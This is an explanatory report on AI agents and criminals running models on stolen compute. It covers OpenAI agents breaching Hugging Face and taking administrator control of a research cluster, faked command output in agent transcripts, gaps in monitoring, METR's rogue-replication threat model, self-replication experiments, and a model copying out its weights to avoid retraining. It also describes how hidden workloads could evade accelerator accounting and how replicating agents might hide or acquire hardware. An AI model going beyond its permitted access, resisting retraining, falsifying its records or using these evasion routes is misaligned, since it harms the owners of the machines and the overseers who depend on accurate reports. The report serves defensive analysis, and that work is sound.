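| A customer's container at Modal, a cloud company | Running commands, relaying internet traffic, downloading files |
| A user's account at an unnamed storage provider | Storing credentials, data and attack code |
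| OpenAI's own research cluster | Starting containers, creating administrator accounts |

This was stolen compute, but neither OpenAI nor METR says that any of these machines ran a model. The timing of the attack also suggests that the models stayed on OpenAI's accelerators, since a copy on a hijacked server could have carried on after its original stopped. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs at OpenAI had ended, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply. METR also attributes the fall to a lack of useful results. Tests of self-replication address whether a model could keep itself running on hijacked servers.

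OpenAI's report mentions no theft of weights, but it does not explicitly state that none left the company. It lists credentials, source code and private datasets among the things that agents took from Hugging Face. METR cannot determine whether any weights left OpenAI because its investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach.

The missing assurance matters because, on 19 July, agents using a different internal model gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack. It later moved them to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. OpenAI has also said it is tightening access to model weights more generally.

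The incident partly supports METR's judgement from May. Within hours of understanding the problem, OpenAI shut down six containers that agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. However, those agents were trying to beat a test and had little reason to prepare for a shutdown.

Earlier attempts to stop the activity had been less successful. OpenAI took the compromised package store offline on 5 July and rebuilt it, but by 8 July agents in new test runs had found another way to the internet. The agents that gained control on 19 July had used keys and code left behind by earlier ones, so the access could continue without any single agent staying hidden.

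### Counting accelerator hours

Security alerts exposed both ROME and the OpenAI agents, but a developer can also look for accelerator use that it cannot explain. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, so a cluster of 10,000 can provide 240,000 of them a day. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, records who started each job, which accelerators it occupied and for how long. Sensors separately measure how busy each accelerator is and how much power it draws. The basic check is a subtraction:

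unexplained hours = hours in which accelerators were busy − hours recorded for approved jobs

An agent secretly running a model on one eight-chip server would use 192 accelerator-hours a day, or 0.08% of this cluster's total, which small errors in the records could easily hide. Checking each server separately is far more sensitive. A server with no recorded job should be almost idle, so one that draws several kilowatts stands out however large the cluster is.

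Such a check finds jobs missing from the records. It would have missed ROME's mining, because the team had already assigned those GPUs to training. It would also have missed the OpenAI agents, whose accelerators were running an approved test.

To find misuse inside an approved job, the developer has to compare the work done with the GPU hours used. If mining took 5% of the GPUs' time, training should progress about 5% more slowly, but reinforcement learning already runs at an uneven pace. In the system that trained ROME, demand for GPUs peaked after each update to the weights, then fell until only a few slow attempts were still running. The software moved GPUs between stages to fill these gaps. A program that ran only in the gaps might use extra electricity without noticeably slowing the training.

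ROME's mining was easier to detect because it sent traffic to the internet. A hidden model that worked only on files inside the cluster would produce much less traffic for a firewall to flag, so detection would depend more on the accelerator records.

### When agents start most of the jobs

If a few hundred researchers start all the jobs in a cluster, an administrator who sees a strange one can ask the person who started it. That works less well once agents start jobs through employees' accounts, because the records list the employee's name whether or not the employee wanted the job. Someone who asked an agent to run a set of experiments may not know whether it needed 20 jobs or 200.

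The number of jobs also makes false alarms a problem. The sandbox system used for ROME can run tens of thousands of environments at once, starting and stopping them as needed. Suppose agents in a cluster start 50,000 legitimate jobs a day and one rogue job. A check that wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate jobs produces 500 false alarms, and staff might have to go through all of them before finding the rogue job.

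Monitoring the agents themselves can narrow the search, but coverage is incomplete. METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

The agents' own records are not fully reliable either. METR found faked command output in about 7% of the transcripts it studied from the Hugging Face attack, all of which appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR studied.

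Scheduler records and power readings are better evidence, as long as agents cannot change them. An agent with administrator control of a cluster, which the OpenAI agents gained on 19 July, might be able to alter the scheduler's records. Readings from power meters on a separate system would be harder to falsify.

A developer can make the records more useful by giving each agent its own account, separate from the employee's, and requiring the agent to state the task each job serves. The developer can also set a spending limit and a fixed end time for each job. An agent could still lie about the task, but investigators would know which agent to examine.

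During an active investigation, a company can also take steps that would normally be too disruptive, such as stopping every job that nobody can vouch for. OpenAI came close to this in July, when it shut down the whole family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July, staff had reported that all of the family's workloads were off. Six days later, they found and shut down another, low-traffic version of the model.

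## Criminals running AI on hijacked servers and accounts

Criminals were running AI models at other people's expense well before ROME started mining. The security company Sysdig coined the name LLMjacking for this in May 2024, by analogy with cryptojacking, the use of hijacked machines to mine cryptocurrency. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.)

Thieves mainly either get hold of credentials for a paid AI service or find a model server that its owner has left open to the internet without a password. The credentials are often an API key, a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. A model server is a computer that runs a model and answers requests. Some intruders go further and install their own model on a machine they have broken into. Reports of this are rarer, but it is closer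 to the scenario that worries safety researchers because the intruder chooses the model.

| | Where the model runs | Who chose the model | What ends the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The AI provider's machines | The provider | The provider or the customer cancels the key |
| Exposed model server | The victim's machine | The victim | The victim closes the connection or switches the machine off |
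| Model installed after a break-in | The victim's machine or cloud account | The intruder | The victim shuts the machine down and closes every way back in |

### Stolen keys and who buys them

In the 2024 case that gave LLMjacking its name, an intruder used an old flaw in a website's software to steal Amazon cloud credentials, then tried to reach Anthropic's Claude through them. The intruder also had a script that checked credentials for ten AI services, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. The script queried the models only to learn what each credential allowed, which is what someone might do before selling the credentials. Sysdig calculated a worst-case cost to a victim of $46,000 a day.

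Actual bills have since gone higher. In November 2026 Google and Mandiant, its incident-response business, described victims who were charged more than $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million in total. One thief made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). That is about $2 a call, far more than a short question to a chatbot costs, so the calls probably came from agents or included very long documents.

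Those calls went through Jet Night, one of several services that Google calls LLM mixers. A mixer pools stolen keys and resells access to subscribers, while other criminals specialise in breaking in and supplying the keys. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. Jet Night would need roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that one victim's bill, and Google believes the service can profit only by using stolen keys.

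Other sellers offer even lower prices, with discounts of up to 97%, and some promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Even so, average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google regards the cost of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI.

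Google sells AI models, cloud computing and security services. Its figures come from incidents that Mandiant was called in to handle, so they probably overrepresent the worst ones. They show that very large thefts happen, but not how common such thefts are.

A stolen key lets a thief use the best closed models but doesn't provide their weights, so the provider can cut the thief off and access may not last long. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) used leaked credentials to make millions of calls in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

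### Counting the exposed servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so it doesn't ask for a password. An owner who changes this default, perhaps to use the model from another room or office, can expose the model to the whole internet by mistake.

Security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for such machines over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). The researchers recorded an observation each time a host answered a scan, for a total of 7.23 million.

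The figure of 175,000 servers is a running total, so it doesn't mean that all of them were open at once. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and produced 76% of the observations. Many of the hosts were on home or telecom networks, where internet addresses often change, so some machines may have been counted more than once. The scans counted hosts that accepted requests from strangers, which thieves could use, but didn't measure how many had been hijacked.

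Most of these hosts could not run anything close to a frontier model. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit numbers. A 14-billion-parameter model in that form takes up 7 GB, compared with 525 GB for Mistral Large 4. If each of the 23,000 persistent hosts had 8 GB available, their combined 184 TB could hold 350 copies of Large 4, but each copy would have to be split across more than 60 machines. Machines that share a model must exchange data for every token, which is very slow over home broadband, so the hosts are much more useful for running thousands of small models separately.

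Some of the hosts may be powerful machines, since 32% were with the largest cloud companies, but the study reports the models they ran and not their accelerators. It identifies 5,000 capable hosts that were available 87% of the time on average, which would suit someone who wanted a steady supply of phishing emails. Small models are also improving, so the same host can run a better one each year if its owner keeps updating it.

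### What a decoy attracted

To find out who uses exposed servers, researchers set up honeypots, decoys that imitate a vulnerable machine and record what visitors do. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe one that the firm Pillar Security ran from December 2025 to January 2026. It logged 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. (Their daily average of 972 would imply 36 days, so one of these figures must be slightly off.)

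A scanner can return to the same decoy many times a day, so 35,000 sessions could have come from a small number of attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other software, rather than for free computing.

The study traced part of the remaining traffic to the website silver.inc. Machines linked to the site test which models an open server offers and how good the answers are, on average two to eight hours after automated scanners find the server. Cohen and Fogel report that silver.inc advertises access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The machine that ran the tests has an internet address in the same block as the site, which is good evidence that the seller checks exposed servers. The evidence of resale would be stronger if a paying customer's requests had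 turned up at the decoy.

An Ollama server running a small open model cannot provide the Claude or GPT access that the site advertises. So much of what the site sells presumably comes from stolen keys, or from exposed gateways that hold a company's keys and forward requests to the provider.

### The hacking tool of June 2026

Sysdig's *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 someone connected an automated hacking tool to an exposed Ollama server whose traffic the company could see. The tool ran elsewhere and used the server only to get answers from its model. It sent the model full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could see how the tool worked.

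The tool's requests to the model covered most of a break-in: identifying the software on a target, matching it to known flaws, writing a test attack, picking passwords out of captured files and choosing what to try next. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and three more on 14 June added roughly six and a half. Every target was on a private network. Some were made-up applications with names such as "Reverb Studio", and others had addresses matching the practice range of Hack The Box, a training site for security testers.

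Sysdig attributes all four sessions to the same operator because they had the same instructions and practice targets and all used Indian residential internet connections. It concludes that the operator was still developing the tool, since new stages appeared during the first day and the wording of others changed. The instructions repeatedly claimed that the hacking was authorised, which Sysdig interprets as a way to stop the model refusing. That is plausible, though a genuine tester might make the same claim.

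Clark's opening paragraph goes further than the evidence by describing attempts to break into a victim's systems. He later acknowledges that the tool's purpose is unclear and might be legitimate, although using the server without permission was not. His colleague Crystal Morin said in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that Sysdig had not seen the tool used against anyone else.

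It is also unclear how well the model worked, because Clark does not report which models responded or whether the tool broke into its practice targets. The tool requested at least seven models by name, but a server can provide only the models installed on it. Three of those requested were commercial models that Ollama does not offer, so the operator had probably switched from a paid service to a free one. Three of the four open models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The fourth was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that someone had altered to remove its refusals.

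Zenity Labs caught three similar operators on its own decoys in spring 2026. One directed a hacking agent at a French auction site, but Zenity blocked the attempt. Another sent the model a list of 150 hacking tools without naming a target. The third used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions meant to suppress refusals, but sent only test messages such as "hello".

### Installing another model

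Google's researchers suspect that a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, installed an open-weight model inside cloud accounts it had broken into. That would let the group use the victims' computing power and avoid the checks that commercial AI services run on requests, according to Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. If so, this was an unauthorised AI system running on stolen compute, though people, rather than an AI agent, hijacked the accounts.

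UNC6508 had previously kept access to some research networks for more than a year, so it might be able to keep a model running for a long time. Ticong does not say how long this one ran, which model it was or what hardware it used. LB.ua reports that both criminal and state-linked groups have installed models on hacked cloud servers, which suggests there are other cases.

In April 2026, another intruder obtained GPUs that the victim company had not been using. A developer had accidentally exposed a credential for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the intruder used it to enter the company's Google Cloud account. The intruder then requested a larger allowance of NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs and started several large machines at the company's expense, ITmedia reports.

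An account like that could be worth more to a thief than thousands of exposed home computers. The RTX PRO 6000, the current card in that line, has 96 GB of memory. Under the earlier assumptions about overhead, seven linked cards would hold the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, and the cloud company would supply the power and cooling. ITmedia does not give the number of GPUs, and some of the intruder's software was of a kind that passes requests to models elsewhere, so it is unclear how large a model, if any, ran on the stolen GPUs.

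The same uncertainty applies to reports of "AI agents" on hijacked machines, because the program that directs an agent can run on a different machine from the model. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal who used a company's cloud account to run agents that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents relied on an AI coding chatbot, which presumably ran on its provider's machines. Switching off the hijacked machine would have interrupted the theft, but the criminal could still have used the model for another attempt.

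The owner of a hijacked machine is more likely to notice if the thief uses it heavily. Morin says a thief using 2 billion tokens a day might cause a visible spike, while one using fewer could go unnoticed. At the rate estimated earlier for Mistral Large 4, 2 billion tokens a day would keep about eight H200 servers busy. In a cloud account, that much use soon produces an alarming bill. On an exposed server at home or in an office, the only signs are a slower machine and higher electricity use. Research organisations, which UNC6508 has targeted, already use a lot of computing power, so an extra model is easier to overlook there. Ticong warns that resetting a stolen password is not enough, because any machines the intruder has already started will keep running.

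## Could an AI system keep itself running on stolen compute? METR's model and the UK's tests

Criminals who hijack servers and accounts can break in again when they lose access. An AI system running without permission would have to regain access itself or find people to help. METR examined this scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) and found no decisive barrier to it. Researchers have since tried many of the steps with real models, mostly on machines they had made easy to break into.

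### METR's model of 2024

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces the idea to July 2023, when METR proposed testing whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. That framework did not require an agent to steal its own weights. METR's 2024 model begins when a developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them or an agent copies them to an outside machine.

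The copies then need money. METR's example is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and persuade a company to pay the wrong account. METR estimated that a 5% share of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The copies use that money to acquire accelerators, which run more copies, which earn more money. METR's threshold for large-scale replication is the computing power of 10,000 H100s. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it might fail sellers' identity checks. METR thought an agent could probably get past basic checks with shell companies, or buy gaming cards from shops. It estimated that gaming cards made up about 10% of the computing power available for inference.

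To avoid a shutdown, the copies would spread over many small, hidden clusters. METR consulted specialists and concluded that agents could probably hide most of these if they used known anonymity tools competently.

The revenue and hardware figures are roughly consistent. Renting two H100s cost $5 to $8 an hour in 2026, so renting 10,000 would cost $220 million to $350 million a year. Those chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers and draw up to 13 megawatts. Under the earlier memory assumptions, the servers, linked in pairs, could run about 11,000 agents on the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4.

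METR's researchers disagreed about how seriously to take the threat. Finding no decisive barrier to replication doesn't show that replication is likely, because a plan with five steps can fail at any of them. Even 11,000 agents would have far less computing power than a large AI company, which could use its own agents to help find the unauthorised ones.

Some of the 2024 analysis is out of date. Getting model weights is now the easiest step, since anyone can download a model that is a few months behind the best. Agents can also work alone for longer. GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compared this with an estimated need to complete tasks that take weeks. METR's later inquiry found that, by early 2026, agents had reached that level on some easily checked projects.

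### RepliBench

AISI published *RepliBench* in 2025 to measure the separate skills that replication would require. The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks covering four capabilities. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text but 86 in a caption.

| Capability | Examples of tasks | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite encryption or other defences | Struggled with the more realistic defences |
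| Obtaining resources | Open an Amazon cloud account; fake an identity card and a matching selfie | Handled cloud websites and cryptocurrency well, but failed the identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Install a working copy on another machine, which must then do the same | Struggled to set up reliable copies from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to keep access |

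The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. These scores are more generous than they look, because AISI used a measure called pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

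A pass@10 of 50% therefore requires a *p* of only about 7%. That may be enough for an agent that can retry without consequences, but it is much less useful to one that alerts a security team whenever it fails.

Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. These two were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running.

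Real replication would require an agent to complete these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. AISI also simplified the tasks and simulated services such as payment companies, so it judged that 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The benchmark is more useful for ruling out replication, since a model that fails an essential task probably cannot complete the whole sequence.

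Some low scores may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

### Joining the steps together

In a 2026 experiment, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told agents to break into a web application on another machine, find a password, log in, copy a model's weights across and start the model (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). A run succeeded if the new copy answered a question. Earlier experiments had given the agent access to the target machine from the start.

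The researchers ran more than 1,000 trials. The table shows some of the results for the simplest target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
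| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4 took over the target in every run but transferred the weights in only 8, which fits AISI's finding that models were weak at installing copies. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 rarely failed to transfer the weights.

The 81% figure is for Claude copying Qwen3.5-122B, not itself, because Claude's weights are on machines that Anthropic controls. The open-weight Qwen models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in 7% of all attempts, but its refusals were inconsistent and rewording the request could get around them.

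The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on one of them. The model broke into a second machine and installed a copy of itself, and each new copy then did the same to the next machine. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there.

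No copy in that chain had to search for its next target, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the same name always led to it. Every target had a suitable accelerator, a simple flaw and no security software to detect intruders. Air and colleagues think that finding powerful, vulnerable servers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm (a program that spreads itself between computers). Experts also told the publication that moving so much data around a monitored network would look suspicious. The Qwen3.5-122B files total about 119 GB, which takes 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit line. That would stand out in an ordinary office,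 but less so in the companies with accelerators worth hijacking, because they move models between servers every day.

### A worm that borrows its intelligence

For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a test worm that installs an open-weight model on any machine with a suitable GPU. Copies on weaker machines, including internet-connected devices, send their prompts to the models on those GPUs. Because the worm runs on stolen compute, each new infection costs its creator nothing extra.

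The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average, it broke into 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4. Its longest chain of copies was seven generations. The paper says the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 flaws the worm identified on average.

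An older worm such as WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, carries a fixed set of attacks, so computer owners can stop it by fixing the flaws it uses. The test worm devised its attacks as it spread. It also read published security notices to exploit three flaws that had become public after its model's training ended. Fixing one flaw may therefore not stop it, because it may look for another.

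The team deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment is stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert spread. Defenders could still stop such a worm by separating parts of the network, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and fixing flaws. The worm's copies also depend on shared GPUs, so losing one GPU could leave many copies without a model until they found another GPU.

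### When would the copies multiply?

A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. Epidemiologists use the same test for a disease:

successors per copy = machines attacked before shutdown × chance of success per machine

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines. At Qwen3.5-122B's 6% success rate against later targets in the chain, it would have to attack at least 17. Real machines have better defences than the test ones, so the actual numbers are probably higher.

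Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and a 2024 Mandiant report cited by Air and colleagues found that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. In 10 days a copy could make at least 240 attempts one after another, so time would not be the limit. It is much less certain that the copy could find 240 machines with enough accelerator memory and a flaw it could exploit.

Smaller models can run on more kinds of machines. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single accelerator and, with some compression, on a top-end gaming card. Models that spread this way would be weaker than the ones that worry METR most, at least until small models caught up.

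### Would a model try?

Palisade's agents copied themselves because they were told to, and by the end of 2025 AISI had seen no model attempt it spontaneously. Under some conditions, however, models go further than their instructions. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out what it took to be its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

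METR's model doesn't depend on an AI system wanting to escape, because a criminal could start the process deliberately and then lose control of it, or never try to keep control. Watkins thinks criminals using AI agents are the more realistic concern for now. The technical barriers are much the same for criminals and runaway agents.

Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication even as models have done better on tests of it. Anthropic's safety policy once required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. Version 2.0, in 2024, made this ability only a checkpoint, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

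### Stealing, renting and buying

An agent or its human partners could get machines in several ways, and each leaves a different trail.

| Source | Identity check | Who can switch the machines off | Work that needs people | Likely warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a cloud company | Varies by company | The cloud company | None, unless the identity check needs a person | Suspicious payments or use |
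| Buying from shops or through shell companies | Little in a shop, more on large orders | Nobody remotely | Collection, installation, power | Unusually large orders |
| Hijacking over a network | None | The owner | None | Extra load, traffic or bills |
| Stealing hardware | None for the buyer of a computer, though a thief may have to pose as a driver | Nobody remotely | Theft, transport, installation, power | A police report |

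Stealing hardware avoids customer checks, and no provider can shut the machines down. Buying it from a shop has nearly the same advantages and gives nobody a reason to call the police. Both require a building, electricity and people to install the machines. Stealing a server therefore makes little sense for agents with hundreds of millions of dollars, while agents with no money would find it easier to hijack computers, which they can do entirely over the network.

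Theft would also be a slow way to reach METR's threshold of 10,000 H100s. If one of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips does the work of two and a half H100s, the highest estimate for the Oakland load, 160 chips, would equal 400 H100s. Reaching the threshold would take 25 thefts of that size, or 4,000 chips in total, and each theft would give the police and insurers another chance to find the people involved. Buying 4,000 B300s would cost about $275 million at the American price of a complete server, roughly a year's income in METR's example.

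A cybersecurity specialist's 2026 matrix of techniques that a rogue agent might use reflects the same priorities. It has entries for hijacking poorly secured machines and for hiring or persuading people to help, but none for physically stealing hardware. It is reasonable to judge such theft unlikely, but the matrix leaves out the obvious possibility that someone an agent recruits to pass an identity check could also collect a trailer. Physical theft makes most sense for a human thief who already has a vehicle, contacts and somewhere to plug the server in, and who wants a few machines rather than thousands.

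### Would shops and shell companies be enough?

METR's argument about purchases is convincing on a small scale. Anyone can buy a gaming card in a shop, and some customers report renting eight-H100 servers without an identity check. An agent could pay people to buy cards, receive deliveries or register a start-up that appears to need accelerators.

The size of the model limits what gaming cards can do. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would need at least 19 of them, joined by connections much slower than those inside an AI server. If each card did half the work of an H100, reaching METR's threshold would take 20,000 cards. A few people can buy 19 cards without attracting attention, but buying 20,000 would take a large network of buyers or wholesale orders that a supplier might question.

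Shell companies suit larger orders, but an agent using one would again have to pass an identity check. Every model AISI tested on RepliBench failed to fake an identity card and selfie well enough to pass a simple check, though AISI expected better image generators to change that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models could not reliably complete. An agent could pay a person to pass the check with a real identity, but that person could then expose the agent.

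So METR was probably right that purchases could supply the first few dozen servers, provided the agents had money and willing helpers. Its argument is weaker for 10,000 H100 equivalents, which would take 500 of the B300 servers priced above, bought in a specialised market. An unknown buyer ordering that many would stand out, and splitting the order among 50 shell companies would require 50 sets of directors, bank accounts and delivery addresses.

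### Could the authorities cut off the supply?

Researchers disagree about whether governments could shut down a rogue population of AI agents once it had spread. Sceptics argue that its size would expose it, because ten thousand agents would commit a lot of fraud, buy a lot of hardware and make many mistakes. They add that even if the police could not stop the crimes, they could make it hard to spend the proceeds on accelerators.

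The opposing view is that the world already has too many untracked chips. Agents could organise themselves into separate cells, each with its own money, helpers and security, so that finding one would not reveal the others. Police have rarely eliminated hacker networks that worked this way, and a single server is hard to spot from outside a building.

The amount of data that machines must exchange limits how small a cell can be. Suppose a large model passes 32 KB to the next machine for each token. A data-centre link carrying one gigabyte a second could handle about 30,000 tokens a second, but a home connection uploading 20 megabits a second could handle only about 75. Delay would limit home computers even more. If 60 of them shared one model and each step took 20 milliseconds, every token would take 1.2 seconds, and an answer of 500 tokens would take 10 minutes. A useful cell therefore needs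 to hold the whole model at one site or split it across sites with fast links. For a model like Mistral Large 4, that means at least one proper server and somebody to look after it. If every cell had two linked H100 servers, METR's threshold would require 625 sites, and anyone running one could report the operation to the police.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments would find it easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain one, because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. To contain one, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult. He rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse.

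His evidence also gives some reason for hope. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Governments could therefore track new chips much more easily than those already sold. Smuggled chips are harder to trace than stolen ones because they may leave no formal records, whereas the victim of a theft knows the serial numbers.

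The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because stopping growth is much easier than finding every copy. If the agents' computing power would otherwise double every six months, shutting down about 11% of it each month would hold it level. That could contain the population for years while leaving hundreds of small clusters running. The agents' old hardware would also fall further behind as new chips became more powerful and governments tracked those chips more closely.

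Whether containment is good enough depends on what the remaining copies can do. A few hundred agents running email fraud would be a police problem, but agents that could help build biological weapons would be dangerous in any number, and threats might not deter them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect against an AI system that has secured its own computing power. The agents' human helpers could still go to prison, so they are a better target for the police than the agents themselves.

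## Protecting servers inside a developer's buildings: RAND's security levels

A developer has much more control over its own buildings than over the roads its servers travel on. It can decide who enters, record every part by serial number and keep the encryption keys for its stored models away from the machines that hold those models. This kind of protection is usually rated from SL1 to SL5, a scale that the American research organisation RAND proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

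RAND's scale measures how well a company protects its model weights. Stealing a server with no readable data on it would not count as defeating any of the five levels, although many of the measures would make the theft harder.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND based its security levels on what attackers can do. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It then estimated how likely five increasingly capable types of attacker were to succeed with each method. Seven of the methods are physical, including an armed break-in and a military takeover.

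| Level | Attacker it should stop | Physical access | Staff | Hardware | Weights in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud company's guarded data centre | Basic training for new staff | Modern machines that resist malicious code | At least 128-bit encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Authorised people only, with a log of visitors | Regular training and practice phishing emails | A view of every device on the network | Servers only, no laptops; 256-bit encryption |
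| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route; frequent sweeps for intruders | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for those near the weights | Machines that do no less secure work, from vetted suppliers | A few central stores that staff cannot copy freely |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Guards on every route; further approval even for a pair of staff; no phones | Some monitoring and occasional integrity tests | Audited hardware; cables that limit outgoing data | A physically separate set-up |
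| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards; nobody works alone | Bodyguards and other protection against threats | Parts from a few highly trusted makers | An isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for hardware theft, because SL2 is not designed to stop insiders. A company at SL2 has guards and a visitor log, but a technician who knows which servers are new and when the night shift ends already has access to the building.

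Screening job applicants has limits. RAND points out that someone recruiting an employee can hide who he is and what he wants. He can pose as a campaigner for openness to one employee and as a critic of fast AI progress to another, and neither would have had anything to hide at the job interview. Colleagues may be better than background checks at spotting such employees. RAND cites an American Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

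The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and nobody has publicly tested a complete SL5 system against the attacker it is meant to stop.

### How far developers have got

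Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. If he was right, no developer in September 2024 could count on keeping its weights from a criminal gang or a dishonest employee.

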